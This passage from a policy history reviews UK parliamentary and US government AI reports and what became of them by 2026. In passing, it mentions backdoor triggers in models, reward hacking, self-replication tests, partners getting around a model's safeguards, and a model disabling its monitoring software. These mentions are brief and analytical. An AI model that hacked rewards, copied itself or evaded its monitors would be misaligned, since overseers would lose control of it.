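The committee's history of AI attributes the recent excitement to deep learning, more data and more powerful computers, and does not mention AlphaGo. It also covers earlier disappointments. In 1973 James Lighthill, reviewing the field for a British research council, doubted that anyone would build general-purpose AI in the twentieth century. In 1983 the government launched the Alvey programme, which spent £350 million on computing research over four years and failed to make British firms more competitive. The committee concluded that excitement about AI would probably not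 last at its current level, and that the government should set clear objectives and check whether it was meeting them.

The Lords committee was more dismissive of long-term risk than the Commons committee. The MPs wrote little about general AI, but they quoted Hawking and Russell's warning against dismissing it, and the commission they proposed could have advised on limits to the progress of AI. The Lords called discussion of the subject out of proportion and proposed no such limits, even though they had questioned Bostrom in person and heard almost five times as many witnesses. However, they went further than the MPs on some other issues that affect long-term risk, including autonomous weapons, the misuse of research and competition between countries.

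### Data and the power of large companies

The committee's main economic worry was that a few large companies would control the data that AI needs. A company with many users collects a lot of data, which improves its product and attracts more users. Small firms and universities complained that they could not compete.

The members wanted the government and the Competition and Markets Authority, which polices monopolies, to review how big technology companies were using data. They wanted public bodies to share more of their data with researchers, with privacy safeguards. They also thought people whose records were in a data trust should have representatives who could influence its decisions, which the Hall–Pesenti plan did not provide for.

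The committee used the National Health Service as its example of what could go wrong. The Royal Free hospital trust in London had given DeepMind the personal data of about 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury, and in return DeepMind gave the trust five years' free use of the app. The Information Commissioner ruled that the trust had broken data protection law. Some witnesses thought hospitals were bad at negotiating with such companies and were giving away valuable public property. The committee asked for a national framework for sharing health data by the end of 2018.

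### Intelligible AI

The committee distinguished technical transparency, meaning that experts can see how a system works internally, from explainability, meaning that the system can give reasons for a decision. It thought that transparency was sometimes impossible and that explanations would usually be more useful to the public.

The committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system that could have a substantial impact on a person's life unless it could generate "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Companies and public bodies might have to delay using deep neural networks that could not do this.

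The committee's rule would have real drawbacks. Suppose a program detects a cancer more reliably than doctors do but cannot provide reasons for its results. A hospital might have to leave it unused while patients died of cancers it would have found. A doctor who could check the program's result with a biopsy might not need an explanation. The argument for the rule is stronger in cases such as a refused loan or a prison sentence, where the person affected must know the reasons for a decision to challenge it. The rule would also have applied to any very capable system that nobody understood, although the members did not propose it for that purpose.

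### Skills and jobs

The committee expected AI to eliminate some jobs, create others and change many more, and it considered all forecasts of the numbers speculative. It wanted industry to match the government's spending on a National Retraining Scheme, and asked for more PhD places, with companies paying half the cost. It also proposed conversion courses of three to six months for people from other fields.

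The government had just doubled the number of visas for people of exceptional talent to 2,000 a year. The committee thought this was too few, and that the visas left out the less famous engineers whom start-ups needed. It also wanted schools to teach the ethics of computing, which the government had dropped from the original plan for the curriculum.

### Legal liability

Courts usually decide liability for an accident by asking what a reasonable person would have done and whether the harm was foreseeable. The law firm Kemp Little told the committee that AI made both questions difficult, because people may be unable to find out how a system reached its decision. If a program that kept learning after it was sold gives a patient the wrong dose, both the manufacturer and the hospital can say they did not foresee the error.

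Chris Reed, a law professor at Queen Mary University of London, was not worried, saying that courts would always find somebody liable or not liable, though he admitted that the cases could be slow and "horribly expensive". Karen Yeung of King's College London replied that by the time a court found a solution, somebody would already have suffered harm. The committee did not side with either and asked the Law Commission, the independent body that reviews the law in England and Wales, to consider whether existing legislation was adequate.

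### Autonomous weapons

The Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Most other governments' definitions depended only on what a person still has to do. Under the American definition, for example, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

The difference mattered because the ministry had promised not to develop fully autonomous weapons. A drone that circles an area and picks its own targets would count as autonomous under the US definition but might not under the British one, because it follows a program without any understanding. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told the committee that the British definition set the bar so high that it was effectively meaningless.

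The committee agreed with Sharkey that Britain was out of step, and feared "stumbling through a semantic haze into dangerous territory". It recommended that a panel of military and AI experts agree a new definition of autonomous weapons within eight months. It did not recommend joining the 22 countries that supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and the British government opposed such a ban.

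### Regulation, public bodies and a global summit

The committee rejected a general law on AI, as the Commons committee and the White House had before it. It thought existing regulators understood their sectors best, and the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should look for gaps in existing regulation. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey had pointed out that companies could avoid a law on AI by no longer calling their products AI.

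The members worried that the government had created too many new bodies too quickly. They asked the Office for AI to coordinate them, write a national policy framework and report to Parliament every year. They also wanted research funders to refuse grants to AI researchers who could not explain how others might misuse their work and how they would prevent it. Few of their other recommendations would have required anyone to consider dangers before doing research.

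The committee thought that Britain could not match American and Chinese spending on AI, and that vague talk of "leading" in the field was unhelpful. It wanted the country to specialise in ethics instead, and recommended a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on a common framework for developing AI ethically. The summit was partly meant to steer countries away from the arms race that the Cambridge researchers had described. An agreement could have reduced long-term risk if the countries with the most advanced AI had taken part and kept to it.

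### The five principles

The committee proposed a voluntary code for companies and public bodies that develop or use AI. It suggested five principles as a starting point:

1. AI should be for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to reduce the data rights or privacy of individuals, families or communities.
4. All citizens have a right to education that lets them flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside AI.
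5. Nobody should ever give AI the "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The fifth principle is a poor fit for the danger of superintelligence, though it looks as if it was written with that in mind. The committee used the verb "vested", and to vest a power in something is to hand it over deliberately, as a general does by sending out a weapon to choose its own victims. People who fear losing control of AI mostly worry about power that nobody meant to give. The engineers locked out of their own power grid, for example, would not have thought they were breaking the principle.

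A stricter reading of the principle would forbid putting a vital service under a machine that people could not overrule. Control of a power grid, for example, includes the power to hurt people, since a long blackout can kill hospital patients. Engineers who give a system that control therefore vest that power in it, even if they hope it will never be used. This reading would be a useful protection against long-term risk, but it would also forbid self-driving cars, which can kill, and missile defences that fire unless a person stops them in time. The committee did not suggest banning either.

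The rest of the committee's text also points to present uses. The members wanted the code to reassure consumers that they were getting a fair deal from AI. The deceptions they described were forged videos and emails that imitate a person's writing, and the violence they discussed was in war. Even for war, the principle is stricter than their recommendation, which was to improve the definition of autonomous weapons, not to ban them.

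Enforcement of the code would have been light. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation might oversee the companies that signed up and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. Some witnesses doubted that voluntary principles would change much. When the committee asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how the company made sure its staff followed its ethical principles, he struggled to answer and said that this was not his "core thinking" as a technologist. The members hoped that the code might later become the basis for legislation, without which a company about to build a dangerous system would have risked only the loss of its seal.

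### The government's response

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018, and the government responded 73 days later, on 28 June, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The Commons committee had waited about three weeks longer for its response. In their covering letter, the ministers Gyimah and James (2018) called the Lords report "timely" and "well-informed". Wired-Gov's *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018) described the response as broadly supportive.

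The government could easily support the report because much of what the committee wanted was already government policy. Ministers had announced the AI Council, the Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation before the report came out, preferred existing regulators to a general AI law, and wanted Britain to be known for safe and ethical AI. In their response, they relied on the three new bodies to carry the work forward. The committee had assigned many of its recommendations to these bodies, so the government could accept them in principle and postpone the decisions.

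On long-term risk there was nothing to accept or refuse, since none of the 74 conclusions and recommendations had raised it.

In the UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018), the clearest refusal was on weapons, where the Ministry of Defence declined to change its definition of an autonomous system. Ministers could therefore keep promising that Britain would not build autonomous weapons, while the armed forces remained free to develop some weapons that most allies would call autonomous.

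## What became of the recommendations and forecasts, 2017–2026

Officials later revised only one of the documents from 2016 to 2018, the US research plan. The first Trump administration updated it in 2019 and the Biden administration updated it in 2023. The British recommendations depended on a series of small public bodies, and ministers had closed, renamed or absorbed most of them by early 2024.

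### The research plan in 2016, 2019 and 2023

Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, and the National Science and Technology Council published its update of the 2016 plan that June. The update kept most of the original text, put new material at the start of each strategy, and added an eighth strategy on partnerships with companies.

The 2019 version repeats the paragraph on long-term safety word for word. Although three years had passed, it also repeats the statement that most researchers thought general AI was still decades away. It does correct the footnote on AI safety, spelling Yampolskiy's name correctly and restoring Sotala's surname.

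Only one addition bears on long-term risk. It called for methods of creating, evaluating, deploying and containing AI safely, and for those methods to keep pace as AI became more capable. Keeping pace matters because engineers may learn little about a much more powerful system from a test designed for a photo-labelling program.

The update also listed what agencies had started since 2016. In December 2018 IARPA announced two programmes on protecting AI from attack. One, TrojAI, looks for hidden triggers planted in a model during training, so that the model behaves normally until, for example, a particular sticker appears on a road sign. DARPA followed in February 2019 with a programme on defending AI against deceptive inputs. These programmes dealt with human attackers, and the list includes nothing on software that rewrites itself or pursues the wrong goal. No agency's mission clearly covered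 that subject in 2016, and none seems to have taken it up by 2019.

OSTP asked for comments again in February 2022 and received more than 60. NITRD reported that most of them touched on ethics or on safety and security. The next update came out in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4. It was the first edition to mention "existential risk", which it associated with the development of general AI "through self-modifying AI or other means".

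The drafters named two more long-term risks. AI might become so entangled with daily life that it causes large, unpredictable social or environmental problems. An AI system might also learn to meet numerical targets without doing the intended task, which is the same problem as the reward hacking of Amodei's cleaning robot. They wrote that these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research, but did not say what kind.

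| Point of comparison | 2016 | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of strategies | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Main passage on long-term safety | 93 words | The same 93 words | 89 new words |
| Danger described | Software that rewrites itself | The same | Existential risk from general AI, entanglement, reward hacking |
| Research topics for controlling such systems | Self-monitoring, confinement, value learning, goals that resist change | The same four | None |
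| Arrival of general AI | Decades away, according to most researchers | The same | No forecast |

In 2016 the October report discussed the danger frankly, while the research plan was useful to scientists seeking grants. By 2023 the plan discussed the danger more frankly but was less useful to them. It still called for some research that could help, such as mathematical proofs that AI systems stay within set limits and ways to measure whether a system's goals match the intended ones. But it presented the proofs as a tool for safety-critical products and the measurements as a matter of security.

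The plan replaced the forecast of "decades" with a description of foundation models, large models trained on huge amounts of unlabelled data and then adapted to many uses. It described GPT-4 and similar systems as having skills that "might begin to resemble intelligence within certain domains", and called for research on the models' false statements, biases and weak security. CSET had urged caution about research that could produce general-purpose AI, but the plan kept such systems among its long-term aims.

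The weaknesses in the 2016 arrangements for carrying out the plan received more attention. Congress passed a law in 2020 that set up a National AI Initiative Office inside OSTP to coordinate the agencies. The working group on AI research now reports agencies' spending under a separate budget category, so the total is easier to follow than it was in 2016, although the category covers AI research as a whole. The strategy on the research workforce had no lines of research in 2016 and ten in 2023.

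### The missing fourth edition

Trump's second administration wanted to replace the 2023 update. In April 2025, NITRD's *Request for Information* (2025) asked the public how to rewrite it to make the United States the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The stated aims were faster innovation, economic and national security, human flourishing and continued American dominance. The new plan would outline federal research for the next three to five years, according to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025).

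One reply came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* (2025) said the plan had always reflected the priorities of whoever was in office, and recommended that its guiding goal be wider use of AI. The history of the long-term safety passage only partly supports the claim about priorities. Trump's first administration kept the Obama text unchanged, and the largest changes came under Biden, whose officials had seen much more capable models.

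The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) again promised a new research plan. On 20 August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still owed an AI plan. This was probably the same plan, so it does not seem to have been published by then. If it had not been, the 2023 edition, which names existential risk, was still the latest well over a year after officials had asked for help rewriting it.

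### Whether anyone watched for milestones

The October report recommended that the AI subcommittee keep a list of milestones on the way to general AI and report on them regularly. The subcommittee continued after the Obama administration ended. In 2023 NITRD still described the subcommittee's job as watching "for the arrival of important technology milestones", the phrase officials had used in 2016.

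The subcommittee does not seem to have published a list of milestones or a report on progress towards general AI. It may have briefed senior officials in private, which Recommendation 10 would allow because it asked the subcommittee only to consider reporting to the public.

Other officials did parts of the job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models for the government. According to *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, CAISI has published evaluations of the Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. With its British counterpart, it also published a preliminary assessment of what another Chinese model, Kimi K3, could do in cyberattacks. This work is close to recommendation 11, which was to watch progress in other countries. But evaluations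 measure what finished models can do, and the milestones were supposed to give warning beforehand. The Wilson Center also found no public record of how agencies use the results.

Recommendation 12 was that companies should keep the government informed. In October 2023 Biden made this partly a legal duty by signing an executive order that required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on the day he returned to office in January 2025, so the government again had to rely on what companies chose to tell it.

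In March 2026, according to people involved in the talks, Anthropic's leaders told the White House that the company's new AI system was an "unstoppable weapon". In June the administration temporarily used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to the system, after Anthropic's partners had found ways around its safeguards. Recommendation 12 was presumably meant to encourage conversations like the one in March, in which a company told officials directly that it had built something important. But it did not specify what the government should do with such news, and in June officials resorted to trade law.

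### The British commission and the bodies created instead

The standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence that the Commons committee proposed in 2016 never came into being. Ministers divided its work among three bodies.

| Body | Started | Share of the commission's work | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 2018 | Advice on ethics and governance | Lost its advisory board in 2023, renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024 |
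| Office for AI | 2018 | Coordination within government | Absorbed into the science and technology department by early 2024 |
| AI Council | 2019 | Advice from outside experts | Ended in 2023 |

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation did useful work on present harms, including reviews in 2020 of online targeting and of bias in decisions made with algorithms. It also helped to write a standard form on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use and why they use them. Ministers had said they would give the centre a basis in law, which would have protected it from later ministers, but they did not do so. The Lords committee had imagined the centre overseeing a voluntary code for companies and withdrawing a seal of approval from those that broke it, but no such seal existed when the centre lost its name.

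Ministers created all three bodies, so they could close them without asking Parliament. The fertilisation authority that Hancock had taken as his model has lasted since 1991 because Parliament created it by statute and gave it the power to issue licences. The Commons committee had not asked for a statute either, so a commission at the Turing Institute might also have been closed.

The AI Council's one clear success was its call for a national AI strategy, made in a "roadmap" in January 2021. The government published a ten-year strategy that September. In it, ministers said they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, which went further than the 2016 Commons report or the government's reply to it. The strategy committed officials to little on the subject beyond working with experts and watching developments.

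The robotics council that the Commons committee demanded "without further delay" did not appear under that name. Its nearest equivalent was the Robotics Growth Partnership, a group of people from industry and universities that was advising the government by 2020.

### The Lords follow-up and the Bletchley summit

Temporary Lords committees no longer exist when it is time to follow up on their recommendations, so the Lords Liaison Committee did this for the AI committee in December 2020, in a short report called "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency". Its members thought the government's many AI bodies needed stronger direction, a concern the AI committee already had in 2018. They recommended a Cabinet committee on AI, a five-year strategy and a chief data officer for the government.

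In 2018 the Ministry of Defence refused to change its definition of autonomous weapons. In December 2023 a new temporary Lords committee on AI in weapon systems asked the government to adopt a working definition, but the government again declined to adopt the one peers wanted.

The Lords committee had wanted the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree on an ethical framework for AI. The government missed that deadline, but held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit concentrated on the kind of danger that the committee had described in 2018 as "out of kilter with reality".

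### The Commons committee, 2022–2024

The Commons committee that examined robotics and AI in 2016 began an inquiry into the governance of AI in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, had promised the robotics council, which never met, when he was science minister. The committee, by then called the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published an interim report in August 2023.

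The members listed twelve challenges for the governance of AI. Eleven were subjects such as bias, privacy, liability, copyright and jobs, several of which had appeared in the 2016 report. The twelfth was existential, as the members noted that some people considered AI a major threat to human life. They said that if this was possible, the rules for AI had to protect national security. This was a change from 2016, when the committee quoted Hawking and Russell without explaining what they feared, although the members gave the idea cautious support at most.

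The MPs also asked for a narrowly drawn AI bill in the next session of Parliament, but the government did not introduce one. In its final report, published in May 2024 just before Parliament dissolved for an election, the committee said that the next government should be ready to legislate if existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. It called the £10 million that ministers had offered regulators for AI expertise clearly insufficient. The 2016 committee had thought it too soon for general regulation and had relied on a commission to judge when it was needed, but without that commission the MPs had to judge this themselves.

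Individual members have since gone further. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, had signed a statement calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems, in a campaign run by the group ControlAI. The statement lacks the standing of a select committee report, to which ministers are expected to reply.

### The AI Safety Institute

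The British body that has done most about long-term risk came from the government rather than from either parliamentary inquiry. In 2023 the government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its technical staff test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and not on bias.

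The institute addresses the problem Nick Jennings described to the MPs in 2016, that scientists could not in general verify systems that keep learning. It also pays for research on controlling advanced AI, as Owen Cotton-Barratt had wanted the government to do. In 2025 it launched a fund of about £15 million for work on alignment.

The institute has more expertise than legal power. It can tell ministers what a model does, but it cannot stop a release, and it relies on companies to give it access. In 2024 Clark's committee was worried by suggestions that some companies had not given the institute access before releasing their models. The 2016 committee had wanted its commission to advise on limits to the progress of AI.

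In April 2025 the institute also published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers without permission. US officials had a similar danger in mind when they listed confinement research in 2016.

### The three kinds of milestone

The first milestone researchers suggested to officials in 2016 was success at broader, less structured tasks, such as having a robot do all routine housework as well as a person.

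No such robot exists, although robots have improved a great deal since 2016. In July 2023 Google DeepMind described RT-2, a robot-control model built from general-purpose models trained on images and text. In situations absent from its training, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the company's previous model. Even the higher rate would be poor in a home, where a robot that tried 50 unfamiliar tasks a day would fail at 19 of them.

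The theory behind this milestone has held up better than the example. AI has quickly moved on to broader tasks in computer work, and an official watching only for better cleaning robots would have missed most of this progress. In March 2025 METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported that the length of tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person. The best model at that point could manage software tasks of about an hour, and later models have gone well beyond that.

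The second milestone was a single method for many applications that had previously needed separate ones. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design they had developed for translation. Other developers found that a large transformer trained only to predict the next piece of a text could also summarise, answer questions and write computer code. They then used similar designs for images and sound. NITRD wrote in 2023 that developers could adapt one foundation model to law, healthcare and science. Developers had clearly reached this milestone by then, and RT-2 is further evidence, since its developers started from general-purpose models.

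The third milestone, transfer learning, began to arrive almost at once. The October report's examples had been translation between new pairs of languages and poetry in Russian. In November 2016, Melvin Johnson and colleagues at Google described a single network that translated between many languages. After training on translation between English and Japanese and between English and Korean, it could also translate between Japanese and Korean, although it had seen no examples of that pair. The quality was lower than for the pairs it had been trained on.

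In 2020 OpenAI showed that its model GPT-3 could do a new task from a few examples in the user's request, without further training. Asking a chatbot for a passable poem in Russian is now ordinary.

Two of the three kinds of milestone have therefore passed, and developers have come much closer to the third in computer work than in housework. Transfer between languages appeared in 2016 and general-purpose language models a few years later, but officials could not tell from any of these steps how much time was left. A list of milestones would have helped them notice the direction of progress, but it would have been little use as an alarm.

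### The forecasts

| Forecast | Who made it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines would overtake people at more and more tasks | Holdren and Smith, October 2016 | Correct |
| Widening narrow systems had made little headway towards general AI | National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Fair then, out of date now |
| General AI was at least decades away | Private-sector experts, as officials reported them in October 2016 | Undecided |
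| General AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years | Holdren and Smith, October 2016 | Undecided until 2036 |
| Excitement about AI would probably not last at its current level | Lords committee, April 2018 | Wrong |

General AI in the 2016 sense had to match a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and no developer has yet shown that a system can do so. The officials' forecast has therefore held for its first ten years. The main reason they gave for it has not, because developers have closed much of the "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI by making general-purpose systems larger and training them further.

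Suppose the 2016 forecast that general AI was "very unlikely" within 20 years meant a 5 per cent chance, with the same risk each year. The chance that it would not arrive was then 95 per cent over 20 years and √0.95, or about 97.5 per cent, over ten. Someone who still used those figures in 2026 would put the chance of general AI arriving by 2036 at only about 2.5 per cent.

That is hard to reconcile with what AI researchers expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, if science continued without disruption. The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047, which puts the chance by 2036 far above 2.5 per cent. A year earlier,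 the forecast for the same question had not reached 50 per cent until 2060.

The same survey also offers the officials some support, since its date for an even chance, 2047, was still 24 years away in 2023. Müller and Bostrom's median date of 2040 was equally far off in 2016. But Grace and colleagues set a much higher bar. They asked when machines would beat every worker at every task, which should come later than matching a typical person in most professions, the bar Müller and Bostrom used.

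The companies building the systems are working to a shorter timetable. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The October 2016 report had described machines that design better machines as possible, but of unknown likelihood. A company's target is weak evidence of when something will happen, but it shows that a leading developer now treats part of that process as a product goal.

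### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

In 2016 the White House advised that fears of superintelligence should have little impact on current policy. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, including spam filters, whereas the October 2016 report used the term for something that did not yet exist. The accord's title alone therefore does not show that the 2016 advice was reversed. The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that an executive order signed at the same time extended the new name to all federal agencies. According to "What's In A Name?" by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026), the order did not change the legal definition of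 AI.

The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists his AI company xAI instead of SpaceX. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) names Musk and Dario Amodei among the executives at the White House. Both had a part in the events of 2016. Musk says he warned Obama about AI, and Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, told the Pittsburgh workshop that the public worried too much about superintelligence.

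The signatories agreed to internal controls on their most advanced systems, internal and external audits, and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that none of this is legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering whether to turn the terms into regulation.

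The accord's content fits the 2016 advice better than its name does. Officials argued then that the right policies would be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. Outside audits are an example, because checking how a company controls its models can help prevent both ordinary security failures and a loss of control. The October report asked companies only to keep the government informed of their progress, but the six companies in the accord have accepted checks on how they run their most advanced systems.

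Whether the accord deals with superintelligence in the older sense depends on what the controls and audits cover. It would if, for example, a company had to show its auditors that a model cannot switch off the software that monitors it.
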